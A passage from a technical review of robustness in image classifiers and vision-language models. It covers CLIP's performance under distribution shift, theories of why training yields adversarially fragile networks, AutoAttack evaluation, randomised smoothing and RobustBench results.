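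*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compared it with ImageNet classifiers on seven test sets with natural changes. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%. If an ordinary classifier fell from 80% to 40%, a classifier with a gap 75% smaller would fall from 80% to 70%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also shows zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy on five test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches, far above the line for ordinary classifiers.

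One explanation for CLIP's success is that it learned better. Its developers argued that a model not trained on ImageNet should be unable to exploit patterns that occur only there. The other is that CLIP's training images came from the web, which already contains sketches, paintings and objects at odd angles. If so, the test sets are unfamiliar to a classifier trained on ImageNet but not to CLIP, and part of CLIP's success is weak generalisation over a much wider distribution.

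*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared two training methods on the same photographs, a part of ImageNet with captions, to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. One model learned to match images with captions, as CLIP does, and the others were ordinary classifiers that learned from labels. The caption-trained model reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0%, 10.9%, 2.7%, 9.1% and 3.0% on five further test sets. An ordinary classifier trained on 30% of the photographs reached 29.3% on ImageNet and 23.1%, 10.8%, 3.6%, 6.0% and 2.5% on the others. The caption-trained model has a clear lead only on the fourth of the five. Learning from captions therefore does not seem to be what makes CLIP robust, and the paper credits the training data. However, both models are much less accurate than CLIP, so the comparison would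 miss a benefit that appears only at larger scale.

The data could help by being varied or by including pictures like those in the test sets. In a small experiment, Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021, *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*) showed that variety can help even when the training set has no images in the test style. They used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, kept one style for testing and added the others to the training set one at a time. Accuracy on the unseen style increased even though the number of training images stayed the same. But each added style also made the training set more similar to the test set by a standard statistical measure, and Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute the whole gain to this. Specialised methods for handling new domains did not improve on well-tuned ordinary training.

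Two other results suggest that CLIP's robustness depends heavily on how familiar a type of image is from its training data. Li and colleagues adapted CLIP to new tasks and found that mild changes of a kind rare in its original training data could hurt it more than they hurt models trained from scratch. Further training on that kind of change made CLIP much more robust. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage over standard models was mostly on natural changes, and that it was generally no more robust on the other tests. We would expect both results if CLIP copes best with the sorts of picture that are common on the web. However, neither study removed such pictures from CLIP's training data, so neither shows how much of its robustness would remain without them.

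It is easier to check a training set for exact copies of test images than for similar pictures. Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet image so that researchers can recognise the image if it turns up in a training set. The border doesn't help them find similar pictures, such as thousands of photographs of other chairs lying on their sides.

### Vision-language models in 2026

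Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. In March 2026, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini tested 11 of these models in *VLM-RobustBench*. All had openly available weights and between 4 and 30 billion parameters. The researchers applied 49 alterations to the images, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. The main results are averages over nine of the models, which answered multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark. These nine scored between 85% and 91% on unaltered images.

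| Alteration | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 |

A person would find the strongly darkened image much worse than the mildly blurred one. Glass blur is also the corruption on which ResNet-50 improved least over AlexNet. Each model lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst setting. The largest losses came from elastic distortion and from resampling, which recalculates the pixels for a different image size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo2 lost slightly more in its worst setting than the 4-billion-parameter version.

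Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way most of these models divide an image into square patches. Glass blur rearranges the details within a patch, while darkening does not. The team did not test this hypothesis by changing the models' design.

Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect mistakes. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers the same for every alteration, but turning a picture upside down can change which object is on top, and inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about colour. Glass blur and resampling are better evidence because they don't change such answers.

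A small loss of accuracy can also be misleading, since a model may be able to answer without the picture. Saxena and colleagues tested this by removing the images. Accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, so the smaller losses on MMMU-Pro are weaker evidence about vision. Multiple-choice accuracy is also not comparable with ImageNet-C scores, where a network has to choose among 1,000 labels. The results show that newer and far larger models still have the weakness, but not how much it has shrunk.

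### Predicting losses without the altered images

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) studied how to predict which classifiers will lose least. They trained many versions of three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as the learning rate. For each version, they calculated many measures from ordinary CIFAR-10 images and compared them with the losses on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, the small-image counterparts of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Several measures that predicted little about accuracy on unaltered test images did help predict performance on altered ones. A measure that works on a standard test set may therefore not work for corrupted images.

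They also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 groups. A choice scored 0 if the chosen network had the smallest loss in its group and 1 if it had the largest.

| Basis for the choice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, or how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly | 0.132 |
| How strongly the loss depends on the pixels | 0.135 |
| Accuracy on held-out, unaltered images | 0.178 |
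| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Loss on held-out, unaltered images | 0.435 |

Sharpness did better than accuracy on unaltered images, but their 95% intervals overlap widely. The groups also included only networks with a very low training loss, and the researchers had not fixed the limit in advance. Accuracy did much better than chance, which fits the finding that rankings often hold when the test set changes.

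The loss in this comparison is training accuracy minus accuracy on altered images, so a network can have a smaller loss than another and still mislabel more altered images. A network with 100% accuracy in training and 70% on altered images loses 30 points, while one with 80% and 60% loses 20. Nakai and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show how to pick the network that will be most accurate in use.

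## 2019 to 2026: why training picks fragile classifiers when robust ones exist

Two networks with the same test score can lose very different amounts of accuracy on altered images. For well-separated classes, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a robust network exists, but ordinary training rarely produces one. Since 2019, researchers have looked for the reason in the patterns that images contain and in the implicit bias of training, its tendency to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

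### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are fragile because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

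average of y × f(x) > 0,

and robustly useful if

average of [minimum over δ in S of y × f(x + δ)] > 0,

where S is the set of permitted changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier using only the first number is right 84% of the time, and one using only the second is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker can change each number by 0.2, the average in the definition falls from 0.71 to 0.57 for the first number and from 0.89 to −0.89 for the second, so the first is a robust feature and the second is non-robust.

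The most accurate classifier uses both numbers and gives the second 40 times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7% of the time, but at the centre of either class, changing the second number by just over 0.125 changes its prediction. A classifier that used only the first number would withstand a change of almost 1 there. Ordinary training doesn't favour this classifier, because its loss measures only how well a classifier predicts unaltered examples.

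The boundary tilts toward a direction in which the data vary little, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. They attributed the tilt to overfitting, but here it makes the classifier more accurate on new examples.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the non-robust features matched the labels. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, added a perturbation with an l2 length of at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network predict that class, and labelled the image as that class. To a person, the result looks like an unaltered photograph with the wrong label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary test images with correct labels.

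They chose the new classes at random for one training set. For the other, they always used the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so every perturbed cat had the label "deer". They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
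| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted labels are the harder test, because a network that learned what a person sees in those images would call an ordinary cat a deer. The trained network gave CIFAR-10 test images this shifted label 16.2% of the time and the correct label 43.7% of the time. It could have learned the correct labels only from the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

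These results suggest that adversarial perturbations exploit more than accidents of one training sample, because such accidents would not help to classify new photographs. They also suggest why attacks on one network often fool others, since networks that learn the same useful patterns share the same weaknesses. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images, attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

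In a second experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it almost as it did to the training image. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% accuracy on the standard test set and 48.2% under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 82.5%. So ordinary training can produce a fairly robust network on suitable data, though making these data required a network that was already robust.

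### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from Ilyas and his co-authors. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, so even this small push creates a correlation that a network can learn.

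Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-label CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Part of the 63.3% accuracy in the main experiment may therefore come from robust features. On the shifted-label images, the same method reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. In that set, robust features consistently indicate the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Goh therefore considered the conclusion from the shifted labels sound.

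The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers features that would not explain the experiment's result. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), another comment by Goh, constructs one by adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one. The reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), accepts that this feature meets the definition but notes that an attack on it would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the shifted labels would then learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label and do badly on ordinary images, which did not happen in the experiment.

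Eric Wallace suggested in his comment that the new network might be copying the old one through its mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it couldn't be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. If it copies the old network's features, and these work on new photographs, then Wallace's suggestion is the same as their own explanation.

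The most serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for perturbations that fool one network but not others, by minimising

loss of the attacked network on the wrong class + average loss of ten other networks on the correct class.

The networks differed only in their random starting weights. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD perturbations made the attacked network predict the chosen wrong class for 99.6% of images, and made a newly trained network do so for 52.1%. For Nakkiran's perturbations, the figures were 98.6% and 0.8%.

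He then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on PGD perturbations scored 23.7% on ordinary test images, while one trained on his perturbations scored 2.5%. His perturbations fooled a network as reliably as PGD's, but they contained nothing that helped another network recognise the objects.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile direction in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise around pixel values of −1 or 1, and 10% of the labels are flipped. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, reached 99.9% training accuracy on 10,000 such images, but a change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

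Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can come from such errors, but claimed that removing the errors would not be enough, because the useful, non-robust features would remain. They also denied that the data are the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, a 2023 paper, nevertheless describes them as viewing the problem "purely from a data (or feature) perspective".

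### Shortcuts that the test set rewards

Some patterns that networks rely on are easy for people to see. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks mostly named the texture, while people named the shape. The researchers also made a version of ImageNet without the usual textures, and Ilyas and colleagues note that training on it made networks more robust to certain corruptions.

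Classifying an image by its texture is a shortcut, like identifying a water bird by the water behind it. An i.i.d. test set has the same textures and backgrounds as the training set, so a network that relies on them gets a high score. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer found a shortcut that people can't see. Engstrom and colleagues report that networks can learn to classify images from only the finest detail in them.

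A shortcut can resist small adversarial changes and still fail under natural ones. Changing the texture of a whole animal can take a large perturbation, but the water behind a bird disappears when the bird is photographed on land. Conversely, some non-robust features remain useful on a new test set. The networks trained on random and shifted labels reached 55% and 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Results under natural changes are therefore weak evidence about adversarial fragility, and vice versa.

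If several patterns predict the label equally well, the test score can't show which a network has learned. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained copies of one image network that differed only in their random seed. The copies had similar test scores, but their accuracy varied more on some kinds of corrupted photograph.

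Nakkiran's perturbations show an extreme form of this. They fooled one network almost every time but hardly affected another trained on the same images. However, underspecification explains only why the score doesn't determine which network training picks. If training chose at random among equally accurate networks, some runs should produce robust ones by luck, but ordinary training on photographs produces fragile networks again and again.

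### Small weights do not mean a distant boundary

A more specific explanation comes from theorems about training. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They assumed training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the logistic loss

log(1 + e^(−y × g(x))),

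where g(x) is the network's score and its sign is the predicted label. This loss is never exactly zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after every training example has the right label. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by the same positive number doesn't change any label. Only their relative sizes matter, and an earlier theorem shows that these approach a solution to the conditions for a minimum in the problem

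minimise ½ × (sum of all squared weights) subject to yᵢ × g(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The solution need not be the true minimum, but it satisfies the equations that any minimum must satisfy.

In a linear classifier, an example's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. Small weights and scores of at least 1 therefore improve robustness by keeping the boundary far from the training examples. Vardi and colleagues proved that this reasoning can fail once there is a hidden layer.

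They considered m training examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another and all have length √d, where d is the number of inputs. One network that labels them correctly has a separate hidden unit for each example, and flipping its answer takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. But in every network that gradient flow can approach, a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) flips the answer on every training example. If m is proportional to d, this length stays bounded as d grows.

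The theorem covers only the training examples, and there must be fewer of them than the classifier has inputs, unless only a limited number of the examples have a score of exactly 1 or −1. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of perturbation also worked on almost all the examples in much larger training sets.

### One perturbation made from all the cluster centres

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limits by studying clustered data. The k cluster centres, μ₁ to μ_k, each have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Every cluster has a fixed label, +1 or −1. Each example is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate.

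They proved that about k × (ln d)² training examples are enough for two things to hold with high probability for any network that gradient flow approaches. It labels nearly all new examples correctly, and there is a perturbation

z = η × (y₁μ₁ + y₂μ₂ + … + y_kμ_k)

that flips nearly all of its answers. The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Here η is a small positive number, and if each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, z has a length of order √(d/k). Yet there is also a network that classifies nearly all new examples correctly and withstands changes of up to √d/8.

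A case without noise shows why one perturbation is enough. Let d be 10,000 and k be 100, with 50 clusters for each label and exactly perpendicular centres. Each centre has a length of 100, and any two are 141 apart. Let P be the sum of the positive centres and N the sum of the negative ones, and take the network

g(x) = ReLU(P·x / 10,000) − ReLU(N·x / 10,000).

At a positive centre, only that centre's term contributes to P·x, so the first unit gives 1, the second gives 0 and the score is 1. Subtracting 1.1% of every positive centre from the input and adding 1.1% of every negative centre lowers the first unit to 1 − 50 × 0.011 = 0.45 and raises the second to 50 × 0.011 = 0.55. The score is now −0.1, so the network gives the wrong label, although the change has a length of only 0.011 × 100 × √100 = 11.

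A network with one hidden unit per cluster avoids this. Each unit computes ReLU(4μⱼ·x / 10,000 − 2), and the score adds the outputs of the units for positive clusters and subtracts those for negative ones. At a positive centre, the matching unit outputs 2 and the others output 0. The same perturbation lowers the matching unit's output to 1.956, while the others stay at 0 because a 1.1% share of their centres is far too small to activate them. No change shorter than 50 can flip this network's answer.

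The bias towards small weights strongly favours the first network. If we rescale both networks to give scores of 1 and −1 at the centres and spread the weights evenly between the layers, half the sum of squared weights is about 0.14 for the first and about 100 for the second. Most of the difference comes from the constants that keep the other units switched off.

Frei and colleagues proved that trained networks, though not exactly like this two-unit example, are still sensitive to all k directions at once. The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres, so it works on nearly every example and on every network of this type that gradient flow can approach. The theorem therefore reproduces both the transfer of attacks between networks and universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images.

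The result holds for any number of hidden units. So even if Bubeck and Sellke's law is right that robustness needs very many weights, adding weights doesn't make ordinary training find a robust network in this task. More data of the same kind doesn't help either, unless the training set is so large that the theorem no longer applies. If the noise is small, copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust, so the network's fragility comes from how it learns.

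### Averaged features and finer labels

Frei and colleagues described where training ends up after unlimited time. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps. They proved that when the centres are perpendicular and the starting weights are small, each hidden unit's weights come close to a multiple of the average of the centres with one label, as in the two-unit example. This settled a conjecture of Hancheng Min and René Vidal in their setting.

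They also showed that more detailed labels can remove the problem. If each training example is labelled with its cluster number instead of just +1 or −1, gradient descent learns a separate centre for each group of units. Adding up the probabilities of the positive clusters, and separately those of the negative ones, then gives a two-class classifier that withstands changes of length proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Some fragile networks also fit the detailed labels almost perfectly, but the implicit bias of gradient descent leads to the robust solution in this case.

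The proof requires the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would need ten billion inputs. But averaging also appeared in an experiment with ten clusters and only 3,072 inputs, so the condition seems much stricter than necessary.

Li and colleagues then tested finer labels on real images. They divided CIFAR-10's classes into two groups of five and MNIST's digits into odd and even, and trained ResNet-18 networks with either the two group labels or the ten original ones. When both kinds of network had to name only the group, those trained with ten labels were more robust to PGD attacks. But ten labels are not nearly enough to make a network robust, since the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues was trained with all ten and was still fragile. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on real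 images also merge many local, meaningful features into one fragile combination. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" would not prevent this merging within a class.

### More features than neurons

A third explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that this arrangement, called superposition, makes networks vulnerable. A layer with 20 neurons can represent 100 features as different directions if only a few are active at once. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, and the network can suppress it with a threshold.

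An attacker can raise a target feature substantially by slightly activating many features that overlap with it. If 100 features each overlap the target by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.05 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This is again a sum of many small effects, but the features involved can be unrelated to the target class. *Toy Models of Superposition* reported that vulnerability to adversarial examples closely followed the number of features per dimension in small artificial networks, but left open how much superposition matters in practice.

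Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When the researchers made the features active less often, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dropped when the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features.

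They had no way to control superposition in image networks, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They compared ResNet-18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of different sizes. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks that try to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features. The reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, whereas a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

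Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change in the networks that would explain the better reconstruction. But on the features account, adversarial training could reduce superposition as a by-product, because a network that ignores non-robust features has fewer features to store. The ImageNet results therefore do not show that superposition caused the fragility. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also argues for an explanation based on interference, using artificial networks and public datasets.

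### Fitting the noise

*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, April 2026) analysed how robustness changes when a network is trained until it fits noisy data exactly. The analysis covers the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training. The network then behaves like a fixed formula that combines the training labels according to how similar each training input is to the new input.

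The task is to predict a number, with training data y = f*(x) + noise. An attacker may move the input a distance r, and the adversarial risk is the average of the largest squared error this can cause. For functions whose smoothness is s (roughly, the number of derivatives they have), no method can do better in the worst case than a constant times

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs. The first part remains even with unlimited data, because f* itself can change within the distance r. Hou and colleagues proved that a wide network reaches this rate if training stops at the right time and f* is smooth enough, with s greater than d/2.

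If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the risk is at least a constant times log(n × r^d), so it grows without limit if n × r^d does. n × r^d is proportional to the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. The attacker can move the input to the training example with the most extreme noise, where the network reproduces that noise. The largest of 100 Gaussian noise values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it.

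Hou and colleagues also considered a modified kernel that produces very narrow spikes at the training points. Its average error on new inputs goes to zero as the data grow, but its adversarial risk still goes to infinity. In their experiments on two artificial datasets and one set of medical records, adversarial risk first fell during training and then rose. It rose sharply with one input but levelled off in the other cases.

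Nakkiran's black and white images show the same pattern in a classifier. The theorem itself covers only regression with a fixed number of inputs. It also assumes that the network's features don't change during training, whereas Li and colleagues blame such changes for fragility.

### How to tell the explanations apart

In each of these explanations, an accurate classifier doesn't have to be fragile, but ordinary training produces fragile ones because its loss doesn't penalise fragility. The explanations differ on which part of the data or network an attacker exploits, and therefore on what would have to change to make classifiers robust.

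Label noise can't be a necessary cause of fragility, because networks trained on the two-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues were fragile even with no noise and practically unlimited data. Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem in the clustered task either, since Li and colleagues proved that a network can be both nearly perfect on new examples and fragile at the same finite time. To find out how much noise matters for photographs, researchers could correct a benchmark's labels and measure robust accuracy throughout training. If noise were the main cause, networks trained on the corrected labels should be much more robust, and those trained on the original labels should lose robustness as they begin to fit the errors.

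The features account and the theorems about training partly overlap. In the clustered task, the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label, gives a useful, non-robust feature under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. But the individual centres are robust, and a network that used the centres separately would lose almost no accuracy. In the example with two numbers, ignoring the fragile one lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 84%. Photographs could resemble either case. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on clean images, but a shortage of data could also cause this. A better test would be to give the same photographs much finer labels, such as the parts of each animal, and train a network on them in the ordinary way. A large gain in robustness without a loss of accuracy would favour averaging as the cause of fragility.

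If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a perturbation that changes a classifier's answer from "cat" to "deer" should mostly activate features that also indicate deer in ordinary photographs. If interference from superposition is the main cause, many of the activated features should have no relation to deer. Researchers could check this with the autoencoders that Gorton and Lewis used, although errors in the autoencoders might make the difference hard to see. A more decisive experiment would give each feature its own neuron without changing the features, but nobody yet has a method for doing this in a real image classifier. If the network stayed just as fragile, superposition could not be the main cause.

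## 2020 to 2026: what training against perturbations has achieved

Adversarial training needs only an attack that finds a harmful version of each training image, so researchers can use it without knowing why ordinary training produces fragile networks. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested defences in 2018, adversarial training was the one that kept its reported accuracy. Researchers have since agreed on a standard way to measure its results, and the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 44% to 75%.

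### Four attacks in one test

Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attack used to test it and the attack's settings, so a high score could reflect a good defence or a badly tuned attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a test that runs with the same settings on every classifier.

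Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with steps twice as long as the perturbation budget and check their progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising, they halve the step size and return to the point with the highest loss so far.

One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a loss that ignores the scale of the network's scores. For a correctly labelled image with highest scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, its basic form is

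−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

The rescaled loss is −0.5 for scores of 10, 5 and 0, and also for scores of 1,000, 500 and 0. With the larger scores, the gradient of the ordinary loss would round to zero, which is why defensive distillation had seemed to work. AutoAttack uses a variant of the rescaled loss that targets one wrong class at a time, and it tries nine wrong classes.

The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that push the classifier towards an error, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands all four attacks.

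Using varied attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 defence kept an accuracy of 89.48% under PGD with the ordinary loss and 35.82% under Square Attack, but each of the other two attacks reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight.

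### Why a fixed attack gives only an upper bound

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test" because a stronger attack may succeed where it fails. In one example from RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack for its ranking, a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered the defence's accuracy to 7.40%.

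Square Attack had done much better than the attacks that use the gradient, which was a familiar warning sign. AutoAttack now warns the user whenever Square Attack lowers a classifier's accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the other attacks reached. RobustBench also excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, give random answers or run an optimisation for every image, because no standard attack tests these reliably.

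Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, checked how much AutoAttack could be improved. They built a new combination of attacks and tried it on 13 networks not used in its design. Under l2 attacks, the new combination reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack. Under l-infinity attacks, however, AutoAttack was on average 0.2 points stronger. The l-infinity scores therefore seem close to the limit of known gradient attacks, though an unknown attack could still lower them.

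A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound. Croce and Hein report an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. For most networks, the gap between the two bounds is much wider.

### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, the vote among noisy copies of an image, can provide a guarantee for large networks, because it needs only the network's answers and not an analysis of its layers. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the network gives label A to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier also returns A for every image within a Euclidean distance of

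R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

As in the theorem about spheres, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula describes the worst case, which is the most easily fooled of all networks that label a share p of the noisy copies A. This network's boundary is flat, perpendicular to the attacker's change, and σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the image. If the attacker moves the image less than that, more than half of the noisy copies are still on A's side.

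If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the guaranteed radius is 0.58. This covers RobustBench's l2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but not all of its l-infinity budget, which allows each value to change by up to 8 brightness steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount c produces a change of l2 length 55.4c, so a radius of 0.58 covers every change of up to 2.7 steps per value.

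In practice, we have to estimate p from a sample. If all 10,000 noisy copies in a sample receive label A, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. Covering 8 brightness steps requires a radius of 1.74, and with this amount of noise, p could differ from 1 by no more than about two in a trillion. More noise would increase the radius for a given p, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. The guarantee is also only that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

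Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that certified defences often need much more computation per image than adversarially trained networks, or withstand real attacks less well. The highest scores on RobustBench therefore still come from adversarial training, which provides no proof of robustness.

### The record and its cost in accuracy

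VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The last column below shows how much lower the robust models' clean accuracy was, on average, than the published accuracy of ordinary models with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Average clean / robust accuracy | Most robust model, clean / robust | Average loss of clean accuracy |
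|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% / 53.44% | 93.6% / 75.28% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% / 76.36% | 95.51% / 87.28% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% / 32.12% | 75.13% / 44.78% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% / 46.69% | 78.80% / 62.12% | 8.5 points |

All 30 ImageNet models had an exact match, but only 60 of the 156 CIFAR models did. The ordinary models also had different training recipes, and about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the first row used additional data. The last column is therefore only a rough measure of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one of any design, which reaches 99.5%.

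The most robust models on all four lists use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser. The newest model on RobustBench also dates from 2024. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, from 2026, classifies 95.13% of unaltered photographs correctly, more than the record holder, but its robust accuracy of 72.03% is lower.

### More images, larger networks and the limits of human vision

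The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. A model from October 2020 reached 65.87%, but the record rose by less than ten percentage points over the next four years. About four years after AutoAttack appeared, Nicholas Carlini said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that progress had plateaued.

Much of the later gain came from training on generated images. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, and their robust accuracy on test images can fall while the training loss keeps improving. To counter this, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 photographs can supply millions more images. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a network trained without generated images had 55.27% robust accuracy. A slightly smaller one reached 63.96% with one million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million, though it also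 trained for longer. A much larger network reached 70.69% with 50 million.

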